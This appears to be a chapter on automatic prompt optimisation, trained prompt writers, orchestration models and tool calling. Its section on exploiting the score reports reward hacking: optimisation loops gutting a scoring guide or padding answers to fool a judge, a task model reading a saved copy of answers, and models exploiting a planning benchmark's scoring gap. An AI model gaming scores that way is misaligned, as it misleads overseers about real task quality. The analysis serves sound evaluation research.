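GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by about 6 points on average with a sixth of the runs. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 questions, each repeated five times, so the difference amounts to fewer than two questions. With GPT-4.1 mini as the task model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, compared with 59.14 for TextGrad. The six prompt searches with this model cost $86 in total.

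Validation used most of the runs. HotpotQA had 300 validation examples, so 6,871 runs allowed at most 22 full evaluations, including the one for the starting prompt.

An optional merge step, which combines parts of two successful candidates, was less reliable. It slightly improved the average for GPT-4.1 mini but reduced Qwen3 8B's IFBench score to 28.23, well below the starting prompt's score. Agrawal and colleagues attribute such losses to when the merges happened and how much of the budget they used. Another possible reason is that IFBench tests kinds of instruction that were absent from the validation set, so validation scores were a weaker guide to test performance.

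### Tuning the templates of a chain

A search of this kind can also write the templates of a fixed chain. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a programming framework in which people define the steps, their order, and each step's inputs and outputs, and a compiler then generates the prompts. For the customer-feedback chain, a developer would specify that step 2 turns problems into categories, and the compiler would find the wording. In the notation used earlier, people choose how $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ fit together, and the search chooses the instructions $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The chain stays fixed once the search is finished.

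The difficulty is that the score often comes only at the end. If the final recommendations are poor, any of the three templates could be at fault, and there are far too many combinations to test. At the setting Agrawal and colleagues used, MIPROv2 proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples. With that many for each of three steps, the number of combinations is

$$(18 \times 18)^3 \approx 34 \text{ million}$$

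MIPROv2 tests a small sample of combinations and uses the results to estimate which others are promising. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced the original version in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, where it beat the alternatives on five of seven programs. GEPA rewrites one step's prompt at a time, in rotation, and its traces include that step's input and output, which give the prompt writer some evidence of where a failure began.

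New wording can change the output format and break a handoff, just as it can in a handwritten chain. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revision that changed a step's output from a single JSON object to a list. The content was correct, but the scoring program crashed on the list, so a good prompt could score zero.

### Winning on ten examples and losing on fifty

Suppose the heating company from the earlier example wants to improve its prompt for rating emails. Prompt A asks for a rating of high, medium or low and adds that a smell of gas is always high. The prompt writer sees that the task model rated two boiler breakdowns as medium, so it writes prompt B, with the extra rule "Any email about a boiler is high." The program tests both prompts on the ten emails the prompt writer has learned from, and on two sets it has not seen:

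| Emails | Correct with A | Correct with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training emails | 7 | 9 |
| 40 validation emails | 30 | 25 |
| 50 test emails | 38 | 31 |

B scores higher than A on the training emails because every boiler mentioned in them had broken down. It scores lower on the other emails because many of those customers only want to book an annual boiler service. A loop that chose prompts by training score would adopt B and reduce the company's accuracy from 76 to 62 per cent, while one that used the validation score would keep A. In a later round, the prompt writer might limit the rule to boilers that have stopped working, and that version could beat A on all three sets. The company should use the test emails only once, after the search has finished, to estimate how well the chosen prompt will do.

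This failure is called *overfitting*. In prompts, it often takes the form of more and more narrow instructions, each based on a few examples, as *TextReg* (2026) notes. But a prompt can also win by luck. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 70 per cent, the chance that a given one would get at least 9 out of 10 is

$$10 \times 0.7^9 \times 0.3 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.15$$

and, if their results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is $1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 0.96$. The loop would almost certainly report a gain of 20 points or more where none existed. Real prompts tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the effect smaller.

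The validation set has the same problem if a search uses it to choose among many prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports an experiment that restarted GEPA from its own best program. With 16 validation examples, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The larger set made the estimates more accurate but did not produce better prompts. A search therefore needs a separate test set even when it has a validation set.

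Part of a validation gain often carries over to the test set. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 revised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. But small development sets can hide large differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on development examples, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on 120 new ones. The worst case of overfitting is in *MAGE* (2026), where GEPA's prompts scored 34.0 per cent on the test, compared with 62.4 for its starting prompt and 70.0 for a fixed prompt that involved no search.

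### When a plain prompt does as well

Searching for a better prompt can only help if the prompt is what limits the task model. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four search methods, including GEPA, with qwen3.8-flash, a recent reasoning model, and found no significant gain from any of them. On a financial analysis task, GEPA changed a score of about 0.67 by only 0.002. Most of these comparisons used 20 held-out examples and a small search budget, so they could have missed a modest improvement. But on 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without finding a revision it could accept.

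Yang and Li distinguish three causes of a model's failures: missing knowledge, too little room for its output, and mistakes about the required format or procedure. They argue that a better prompt helps only with the third. When they limited outputs to 150 tokens, every method scored equally badly.

The largest gain in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a study of two locally run models, fits this account. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of 500 maths problems by 5.6 points, to 94.0 per cent. It mainly added rules about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals and putting only the final answer in the box.

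The claim about knowledge is too strong, though, because a prompt can supply missing facts if many tasks need the same ones. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for an unfamiliar AMD chip, and gave the prompt writer the relevant pages of the manual whenever the code failed to compile. A single prompt with the resulting lessons raised the average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4 to 27 per cent. The search used the same tasks as the test, so this does not show that the lessons would help with new programs. Science questions are harder to help this way because they mostly need different facts, and a prompt can't list them all.

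More varied examples may also help. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) used each failure to revise the prompt and to create new training examples that tested the same weakness. Across eight benchmarks, this method scored 16.5 points higher than the original prompts.

Sometimes using a better model is simpler than rewriting the prompt. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GEPA tuned a prompt that Claude Haiku 4.5 used to find invented citations. Haiku's false-alarm rate fell from 47 to 22 per cent, but the share of invented citations it caught also fell, from 87 to 75 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90 per cent with the original prompt, at a similar false-alarm rate.

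Changing the model can also undo the benefit of a search. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did not reliably help other models, and handwritten prompts were better for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks. However, Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B still raised scores by 9 points on GPT-4.1 mini. Developers who switch models therefore need to retest the tuned prompt against a plain one.

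### Prompts that exploit the score

Held-out examples offer little protection against a flawed score, because the flaw usually affects them too. The loop optimises for whatever the score rewards. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing the goal of the search, so that GEPA looked for prompts that made the task model fail without contradicting the task. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

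Wahi ran prompt-rewriting loops in production for several months and saw the same thing happen by accident. One loop revised the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and judged each prompt by how far the model's ratings were from reference ratings. The prompt writer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then produced text without any ratings, and the program silently entered a 3 for each missing one. Because the reference ratings averaged close to 3, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected the broken prompt, and a human audit caught the mistake.

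In another loop, a model judged whether explanations of contract problems matched the expected ones. The prompt writer made the task model start every explanation with a standard passage full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the task model was no better at finding problems. Wrong answer keys did more lasting damage. A software error had marked some contracts as acceptable even though they lacked tax clauses, so the loop treated correct warnings as mistakes and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

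This kind of exploitation is known as *reward hacking*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that it can also arise through training or through selection among finished outputs. When it occurs in a prompt, people can find the offending text and measure its effect. Yang and Li did this with GPT-6, after GEPA had raised its financial analysis score from 0.704 to 0.844. The new prompt contained a section of rules that closely followed the scoring criteria. Removing that section lowered the score by 0.035, so about a quarter of the gain came from those rules and the rest from clearer instructions for the task. Even that quarter is not necessarily cheating, because the rules are useful if the company needs the format that the criteria reward. They are not useful if the format only makes scoring easier.

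An accurate score can also leave out something important. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a GEPA prompt made Qwen3-8B a stronger game player. But in 200 games against a simple opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6, because the model kept repeating the same few strategies.

Wahi's loops now use ordinary code to reject any revision that breaks the output format, even if a model has approved it. They also include test cases that no honest answer can pass. The idea for these cases came from a set of 47 in which one faulty case required the task model to report a full stop as a fatal violation. Some runs passed all 47, including the faulty one, because the task model had found a saved copy of the answers. Without access to the files, it passed 68 per cent of the cases.

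## Finetuning a model to write prompts

People who tried metaprompting with the original GPT-3 had good reason to expect to need finetuning. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. Given "Write a prompt that sorts customer emails", it might write a suitable prompt, but it might also write another similar request, as if continuing a list. The obvious remedy was to collect pairs of tasks and good prompts and train the model on them.

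Training models to follow instructions made finetuning them specifically to write prompts unnecessary in simple cases. In the method OpenAI published in March 2022, people wrote sample answers to requests and ranked the model's outputs, and further training made the preferred kinds of answer more likely. A person can request a prompt like any other text, so a model trained this way can usually write one. However, a person who ranks two prompts by reading them can judge only which looks clearer, and has to run them to find out which leads another model to more correct answers.

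Finetuning can add that missing feedback. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) had a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters write prompts for three reasoning tests. Its prompts raised another model's accuracy by 5.5, 4.4 and 17.1 percentage points before finetuning, and by 16.8, 12.2 and 41.4 points after.

### How RLPE works

RLPE stands for Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Here the outputs are prompts. The prompt writer is Qwen 3.5 9B, and the task model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights stay the same. Training repeats these steps:

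1. The prompt writer receives ten traces. Each contains a question, the task model's reasoning and reply, its score and the correct answer.
2. The writer produces a system prompt and a template with a slot for the question.
3. The task model answers the same ten questions again under the new prompt.
4. The writer's reward is the share of correct answers.

Once trained, the writer runs only once per task, because developers can reuse its prompt for every question in the task. They don't need access to the task model's weights, so the method works with commercial models.

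As in the prompt searches described earlier, the aim is to maximize average accuracy over all the questions in a test. The reward estimates that average from the ten questions in the traces.

The model writing the prompt sees the correct answers to the questions that determine its reward, so it could score well by copying them into the prompt. Its instructions include a warning that the prompt must serve the whole test. Singhal and colleagues also took the final scores from other questions, where copied answers would be useless, so the gains there must come from something more general.

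An output in the wrong format receives a fixed reward of −0.1, and the task model never runs. A valid prompt can't score below 0, so even one that makes the task model fail every question scores higher than an output the scaffold can't parse.

### One training step

RLPE trains the prompt writer with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the comparison with GEPA described earlier, GRPO trained the task model itself.

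GRPO has the writer produce several prompts from the same traces and compares their rewards. If a group of $G$ prompts has rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the *advantage* of prompt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the writer produces four prompts, under which the task model answers 2, 4, 4 and 6 of the ten questions correctly. The rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.4. The standard deviation is

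$$\sqrt{\frac{(-0.2)^2 + 0^2 + 0^2 + 0.2^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.141$$

Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by 0.141 gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes the fourth prompt's wording more likely and the first prompt's wording less likely. The two middle prompts have no direct effect.

A prompt's advantage depends on the rewards of the others in its group. If the first output had been malformed, with a reward of −0.1, the mean would have fallen to 0.325 and the advantages would have been about −1.64, 0.29, 0.29 and 1.06. Training would then have made the two middle prompts slightly more likely, although they were no better than before.

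The size of each change is limited. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the updated writer produces prompt $i$, divided by the probability before the update. Leaving out an optional penalty that RLPE doesn't use, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, for example, making the fourth prompt more than 1.2 times as likely in one update brings no further gain. This limit matters because a score from ten questions is partly luck.

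Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer for each test. Each writer was trained for 50 steps, with 32 groups of eight prompts per step, or 12,800 prompts in total. Training each one took 9 to 14 hours on five Nvidia B200 processors.

If all the prompts in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the writer learns nothing. Questions that the task model always gets right, or always gets wrong, push the rewards in that direction. Singhal and colleagues therefore collected some prompts that had done well in early experiments and some that had done badly, and ran each question five or six times with each set. They kept a question $q$ only if

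$$p_{\text{high}}(q) > p_{\text{low}}(q)$$

where the two sides are the shares of correct answers under the good and the bad prompts. The filter removed up to half of the training questions for some tests. It left the validation and test questions alone, so the final scores include questions that no prompt can help with.

### RLPE's results

The three training tests were Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard, or BBEH (many kinds of reasoning problems), and PlanBench (planning how to stack blocks). None of the writers trained on a fourth test, JustLogic, which covers logical deduction. The table gives the task model's percentage of correct answers. The baseline and untrained scores on the first three tests were calculated from the reported gains.

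| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Untrained Qwen 9B | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| claude-opus-5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| GEPA | below RLPE | below RLPE | 50.8 | 65.5 |
| TextGrad | below RLPE | below RLPE | 51.5 | 58.4 |

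RLPE had the best scores on Enigmata and BBEH, even though GEPA and TextGrad used gpt-5.6-sol to write prompts and could use a validation set to choose among them. RLPE's scores are averages over ten prompts, each written from a different set of ten traces, with no selection among the prompts.

The comparison with the two large models favours the trained writer. Each model saw ten traces before writing a prompt, but the trained writer had already practised on about 1,000 questions from the same test. It could have learned what a good Enigmata prompt looks like and written much the same one every time. JustLogic avoids this problem, and there the three trained writers beat the untrained one by 3 to 4.4 points, came close to claude-opus-5, and finished well behind gpt-5.6-sol and GEPA. The training improved prompt writing in general, but by much less than the main results suggest.

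Longer reasoning may also explain part of the gain. Singhal and colleagues chose tests on which gpt-oss-20b improved by roughly 10 to 15 points or more when they raised its reasoning effort, and then ran it at low effort. One prompt the trained writer produced for BBEH forbids phrases such as "I guess" and "probably", and requires every intermediate step and a check before the answer. A developer could get some of the same effect by raising the effort setting.

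On PlanBench, claude-opus-5 led by 11.5 points. This test required more than general advice, because the task model received the rules of the block world only if the writer put them into its prompt. Singhal and colleagues had trained RLPE's writer on a version that accepted any valid plan, however long. Many of the large models' prompts took advantage of this by telling the task model to put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks from there. One included the explanation that "extra moves cost nothing". RLPE's writer never came up with this strategy.

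Singhal and colleagues discovered the problem only after training, and switched the evaluation to a version that accepts only the shortest plans. The scores of gpt-5.6-sol fell by 23.0 points, those of claude-opus-5 by 20.3 and those of RLPE by 15.9. On the original version, RLPE would have trailed both large models, by about 4 and 16 points. Finding a gap in the scoring rules by reading the traces closely takes skill, but that skill is not always welcome in a prompt writer.

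### New task models and revised prompts

Singhal and colleagues also gave the writer trained on Enigmata traces from five new task models and had it write new prompts for each. The average gain was 12.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the original task model, but only 1.2 for gpt-5-nano. The other three did worse than with the baseline prompt, by 2.7 points for gpt-5.4-nano, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.4 for gemma-4-26b. The best of the ten prompts for gpt-5-nano gained 8.5 points, but this figure is optimistic because the same test questions were used to pick the prompt and to measure its gain.

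The writer was trained only to write prompts from scratch, but it could also revise them. When each model revised the same ten prompts from the untrained Qwen model, RLPE's versions gained 9.6 points on Enigmata, compared with 2.8 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.0 for claude-opus-5. On BBEH the gains were similar, at 4.7, 4.4 and 4.2 points. RLPE's revised Enigmata prompts scored about 49.9 per cent, slightly below the 51.6 per cent for the prompts it wrote from scratch. It may therefore have mostly replaced the old prompts with the kind it had learned to write.

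Models gained little from revising their own prompts, even with fresh traces, and nearly all the gains were under 3 points. The exception was the untrained Qwen model on PlanBench, which improved its weak prompts by about 9 points. A single revision seems to help when the reviser can write a better prompt than the original author did, which a model revising its own work usually can't.

### Other kinds of prompt writer

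Trained prompt writers differ in what information they receive and how often they run. Singhal and colleagues compare RLPE with several earlier designs. PRewrite (2024) and Prompt-MII (2025) produce one reusable prompt from a description of the task or from examples with correct answers. They receive no information about how the task model behaves, so the prompt can't be tailored to prevent its mistakes. Advisor Models (2025) and Prompt-R1 (2025) receive this information but have to run again for every question. Advisor Models adds advice to each question, while Prompt-R1 prompts the task model over several turns and then gives the answer itself.

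*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) trains a model to write system prompts for agents. The model runs after each batch of tasks.

| Method | What the writer sees | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| PRewrite | A description of the task | Once per task |
| Prompt-MII | Examples with correct answers | Once per task |
| RLPE | Ten traces | Once per task |
| Shalev and colleagues | The current system prompt and three or five runs by an agent | After each batch |
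| Advisor Models | The question, with feedback on the task model | For every question |
| Prompt-R1 | The question and the task model's replies | For every question, over several turns |

To rate 10,000 emails, a company would call a writer like RLPE's once and one like Advisor Models' 10,000 times. The extra calls let the second writer adapt its advice to each email, which is more useful when the emails need very different treatment than when the task model keeps making the same few mistakes.

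### System prompts for agents

In Shalev and colleagues' method, an agent attempts a few tasks, and the prompt writer reads everything the agent did and rewrites its system prompt. The agent then attempts new tasks of the same type once each, so the prompt has to contain lessons that apply beyond the tasks already seen. Both models are Qwen2.5-7B, but only the writer's weights change.

To create training data, Shalev and colleagues ran this loop 128 times for four turns each, which gave 512 combinations of a prompt, the agent's runs and their tasks. In each training step, the writer produced eight new prompts for a combination, and the agent repeated the same tasks under each one. The agent's average success under a prompt was the reward that GRPO used to train the writer. As with RLPE, a prompt could earn a high reward by fitting the tasks the writer had just seen, so the researchers told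 the writer in its instructions that the prompt was for future tasks.

Shalev and colleagues guarded against memorised prompts by testing on types of task that were absent from training. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a house. Training included heating and cleaning objects, and the test included cooling them. MiniHack is a set of small grid worlds, where the test tasks included finding an item and reading it. The table gives the agent's success rate in per cent after ten turns, using the best prompt from each loop:

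| Test task | Starting prompt | Untrained, 3 runs | Trained, 3 runs | Untrained, 5 runs | Trained, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and place an object | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Place two objects | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
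| Zap an item | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained writer did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the cooling task, one of its prompts told the agent to look for the fridge. It must have learned this from the agent's failures, because nothing in training involved cooling. But the untrained writer had already achieved most of the improvement on that task. The gains over the starting prompt are also somewhat inflated, because the same tasks were used to choose the best prompt and to measure its success. This affects both writers, so the comparison between them is fairer.

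Shalev and colleagues report that prompts kept improving after turn 4, where the training loops ended. Between 32.5 and 55 per cent of the best prompts came from later turns, depending on the test and the number of runs. This is weak evidence, since about 60 per cent would come from turns 5 to 10 even if the prompts were equally good at every turn. The best result so far also cannot fall as the loop continues.

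The prompt-writing models trained on MiniHack gave mixed results in ALFWorld. With five runs per turn, the trained model beat the untrained one on four of six task types, and it nearly doubled the success rate on heating objects, from 21.9 to 40.6 per cent. With three runs per turn, it did worse on all six. Shalev and colleagues suggest that small batches made the training less effective. If an agent fails every task under all eight prompts, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

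### Learning to make recursive calls

A model can also learn metaprompting by imitation. Zhang and colleagues trained RLM-Qwen3-8B on examples from a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder, which had worked through 750 long-document tasks as a recursive language model. They discarded attempts that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072 of the original 2,250. Each turn by the lead model became a training example, with the preceding history as the input and that turn's output as the target.

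They trained only the lead model's part. A worker call in this system is an ordinary request to read a passage or answer a question, which a general model can already handle. The lead model has the harder task of writing the code that divides the input and deciding when a worker is useful.

In 16 per cent of turns in its examples, the larger model used the command for a final answer incorrectly, and in another 13 per cent it confused an answer with the name of a variable that held one. Zhang and colleagues corrected the common errors with a program before training, which made the small model much better. After training, its scores on the four long-input tests were a median of 28 per cent higher than before, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. Training took 48 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100. The tests came from a different collection than the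 training tasks, so the model had learned something about the method itself.

Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce two particular passages in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The training improved its performance on texts of up to a million tokens with eight such passages.

That result raises the question of why recursive training should carry over to longer problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied it with small models that evaluate expressions such as

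$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{double}(2)),\, 1)$$

keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16 and so 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model trained on the full record of each calculation. The other trained on the same calculations as a recursive model, seeing only the current subtask, so while it squared 4 it had no access to the rest of the expression.

On calculations like those in training, both models became nearly perfect, though the recursive one needed somewhat fewer examples. On longer ones the difference was large. The table compares their accuracy by the length of the full record, relative to the longest allowed in training:

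| Length of the record | Isolated subtasks | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 times | 99.6 to 100 | 99.6 to 100 |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

With ten possible digits, guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The recursive model became less accurate on the longest calculations because some subtasks were also longer than any in training.

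Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. Let $x$ be the full record, $\Pi(x)$ the part that belongs to the current subtask, and $g$ the correct rule for solving it. The correct next step is then

$$f(x) = g(\Pi(x))$$

A model that reads all of $x$ can learn this rule, but it can also learn a simpler one that fits the training data, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the record. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a rule is shorter than the shortest rule that uses only $\Pi(x)$, it must give a wrong answer to some familiar subtask when the surrounding text is removed. Otherwise, the same rule would work on the subtask alone, and the shortest rule that uses only $\Pi(x)$ could not be longer.

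To test this, they created training data in which a visible number always matched the answer, then broke that connection. The full-record model's accuracy fell from 100 to 7 per cent, and it gave the misleading number in 93 per cent of cases. The recursive model, which couldn't see that number, still got 87 per cent right.

This supports training on isolated tasks, but the conditions were favourable. The models had six layers, every subtask contained all the information it needed, and the training data already showed how to divide each expression. In practice, a lead model has to work out the division and write the missing information into each prompt.

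### Training a lead model to assign tasks

The Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, learns to do exactly that. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to divide a problem among larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists. For a programming problem, a plan might be:

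```
workers  = [2, 0]
subtasks = ["Work out a fast method for this problem.",
            "Write the method above as a Python function."]
access   = [[], ["all"]]
```

Worker 2 plans the method and worker 0 writes the program. The third list determines which earlier results each worker receives, so the Conductor can also learn when it helps to withhold them. The last worker's output is the answer to the user.

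The reward is 0 if the scaffold can't parse the lists, 0.5 if it can but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training used GRPO for 200 steps on only 960 problems, with no labels for which plans were good. Early in training, the model wrote sensible subtasks but rarely included a step to check the result. By the end, it was using planners and reviewers, and it used about two steps for factual multiple-choice questions and three or four for programming.

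Across seven tests, the Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent, against 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single worker. On graduate-level science questions it scored 87.5, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 84.8. The gap was wider in a more controlled comparison on three tests absent from training, where the Conductor scored 61.9 per cent and the best worker 52.3. A plan took three worker calls on average, so some improvement is to be expected. But Nielsen and colleagues let each worker revise its own answer up to five times, and the Conductor still did better on the tests where they tried this.

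Part of the gain comes from choosing the right worker, which a simple classifier could do without writing anything. To separate this skill from writing subtasks, Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters. It learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions, but the larger model still scored higher on programming problems, which they attribute to better-written subtasks. A version that could call itself to revise its plan raised the controlled average by about one more point, to 63.0. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), Sakana's later Fugu-Ultra uses the same framework.

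*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained an even smaller lead model, with 4 billion parameters, to answer questions about images. At each step, the lead model can choose an expert model and a skill, such as reading charts, and write a query for them. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, with a penalty of 1 for breaking the format. The experts' replies are also in the lead model's context, but training changes only how likely the lead model's own words are. MAESTRO averaged 70.1 per cent on ten tests, slightly above GPT-5's 69.3. Without training, the lead model averaged 52.7 per cent, below the 54.7 for answering directly, so a small model apparently needs training before delegating helps.

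*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) first trained its 4-billion-parameter lead model to imitate 4,470 successful runs by a larger model, with preference for runs that had recovered from a failed tool. It then trained the lead model with reinforcement learning on 3,742 maths problems. A filter similar to RLPE's kept only problems that a larger model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

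The best-documented commercial-scale example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning taught its lead model when to create workers, and that the model can direct up to 100 of them over 1,500 steps. Moonshot's training also uses a measure called "critical steps" to penalise the lead model for starting workers in parallel without making real progress.

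Kimi K2.5 learned to run many workers at once, and it had the highest average number of simultaneous workers in *SwarmBench* (2026), a comparison of models as leads. But it did not save the most time relative to running the same work in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer workers and saved at least as much time, because the saving depends on how well the lead model avoids repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

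## API calls the model designs for itself

A lead model that writes a task for a worker determines the text of the next call, but that call also needs settings. An *API call* is a request that one program sends to another through an application programming interface (API). A request to a language model is one kind. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, part of the current documentation for Claude, includes an example about sales figures, which looks roughly like this:

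```
model:       claude-opus-5-5
max_tokens:  4096
messages:    "Which region had the highest revenue?"
tools:       query_database (one text argument, "sql")
```

The first line selects the model, which determines its ability and the price of each token. The second line limits the output to 4,096 tokens, cutting the answer off there even if it is unfinished. The last line lists the tools the model may request. Many APIs also accept a temperature or, for reasoning models, an effort level that affects how much the model reasons before it answers.

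Most of these settings lie outside the prompt, so writing "use a temperature of 0.2" in the next prompt doesn't change the temperature. To choose a setting, the model has to write the value where the scaffold will read it, and the scaffold has to copy it into the next request.

In the early forum thread *Use GPT-3 to generate GPT-3 prompts*, the original poster got working prompts but couldn't get suitable temperatures and other settings along with them. Another user recommended finding the temperature by repeated testing, which is impractical for a prompt that will run only once. The output limit was no easier to predict, since the poster's longest prompt, which described a calculator, produced a single number.

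The author considered training a separate model to predict the settings from past prompts and outputs, or asking GPT-3 to choose its own limits. For the second option, the author advised verifying every request, because the program might otherwise "cost you a fortune per request".

Choosing settings is now a routine feature. In OpenAI's Codex, developers can define types of subagent, each with its own model, reasoning effort and file access. If they leave out a setting, the subagent inherits it from its parent. OpenAI recommends high effort for tracing complex logic and low effort for simple tasks where speed matters.

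The lead model can choose a setting only if the scaffold provides a field for it. In July 2026, users in the forum thread *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* complained that they could no longer have an expensive model plan a job and cheaper ones carry it out. One user found that the new tool for starting subagents had only three fields: a task name, a message, and the amount of earlier conversation to include. Without fields for model and reasoning effort, every subagent inherited the parent's settings, even if the user had asked for different ones.

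### From text to action

A model can also request calls to other programs, such as a database or a search engine. It does this by writing text, and the scaffold does the rest:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that includes each tool's name, its description and a *schema*, which specifies the arguments the tool takes and their types.
2. The model outputs a structured request.
3. The scaffold parses the request and checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that the rules permit the action.
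4. The scaffold runs the tool, using its own password or key.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the next prompt, and the model either answers or makes another request.

For the sales question, the request in step 2 might be:

```
{"name": "query_database",
 "input": {"sql": "SELECT region, SUM(revenue)
                   FROM sales GROUP BY region"}}
```

The model never connects to the database directly, so developers can block an action in step 3 or restrict it in step 4, regardless of what the model writes. Step 5 adds a risk because a tool can return a web page or email that contains injected instructions.

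### Toolformer

The original GPT-3 was not trained to write API calls. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could learn to write them from only a handful of human examples per tool. The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and the tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a translator.

For each tool, they prompted GPT-J to insert possible calls into ordinary web text. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, for example, it could insert `[Calculator(400 / 1400)]` before the percentage. A program ran each call and kept it only if the result helped GPT-J predict the words that followed:

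$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

$L^+$ is the model's prediction error on those words when it has both the call and its result. $L^-$ is the lower of its errors with neither and with the call alone, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Schick and colleagues then finetuned GPT-J on the texts with the remaining calls.

A question about the length of the Nile, inserted just before the figure, reduced the error by 2.08. A calculator call dividing 85 by 23, inserted in a sentence about 85 patients (23 per cent), slightly increased it. The measure was imperfect, since a search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant song but scored 0.92, higher than a useful translation at 0.70.

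On three sets of maths problems, the finetuned model scored 40.4, 29.4 and 44.0 per cent. With its tools disabled, it scored 14.8, 6.3 and 15.0 per cent. GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger, scored 14.0, 10.0 and 19.8 per cent. The finetuned model used the calculator for 97.9 per cent of the problems, partly because the scaffold started a tool call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. On a set of factual questions, this rule raised the share of questions with a tool call from 8.5 to 100 per cent.

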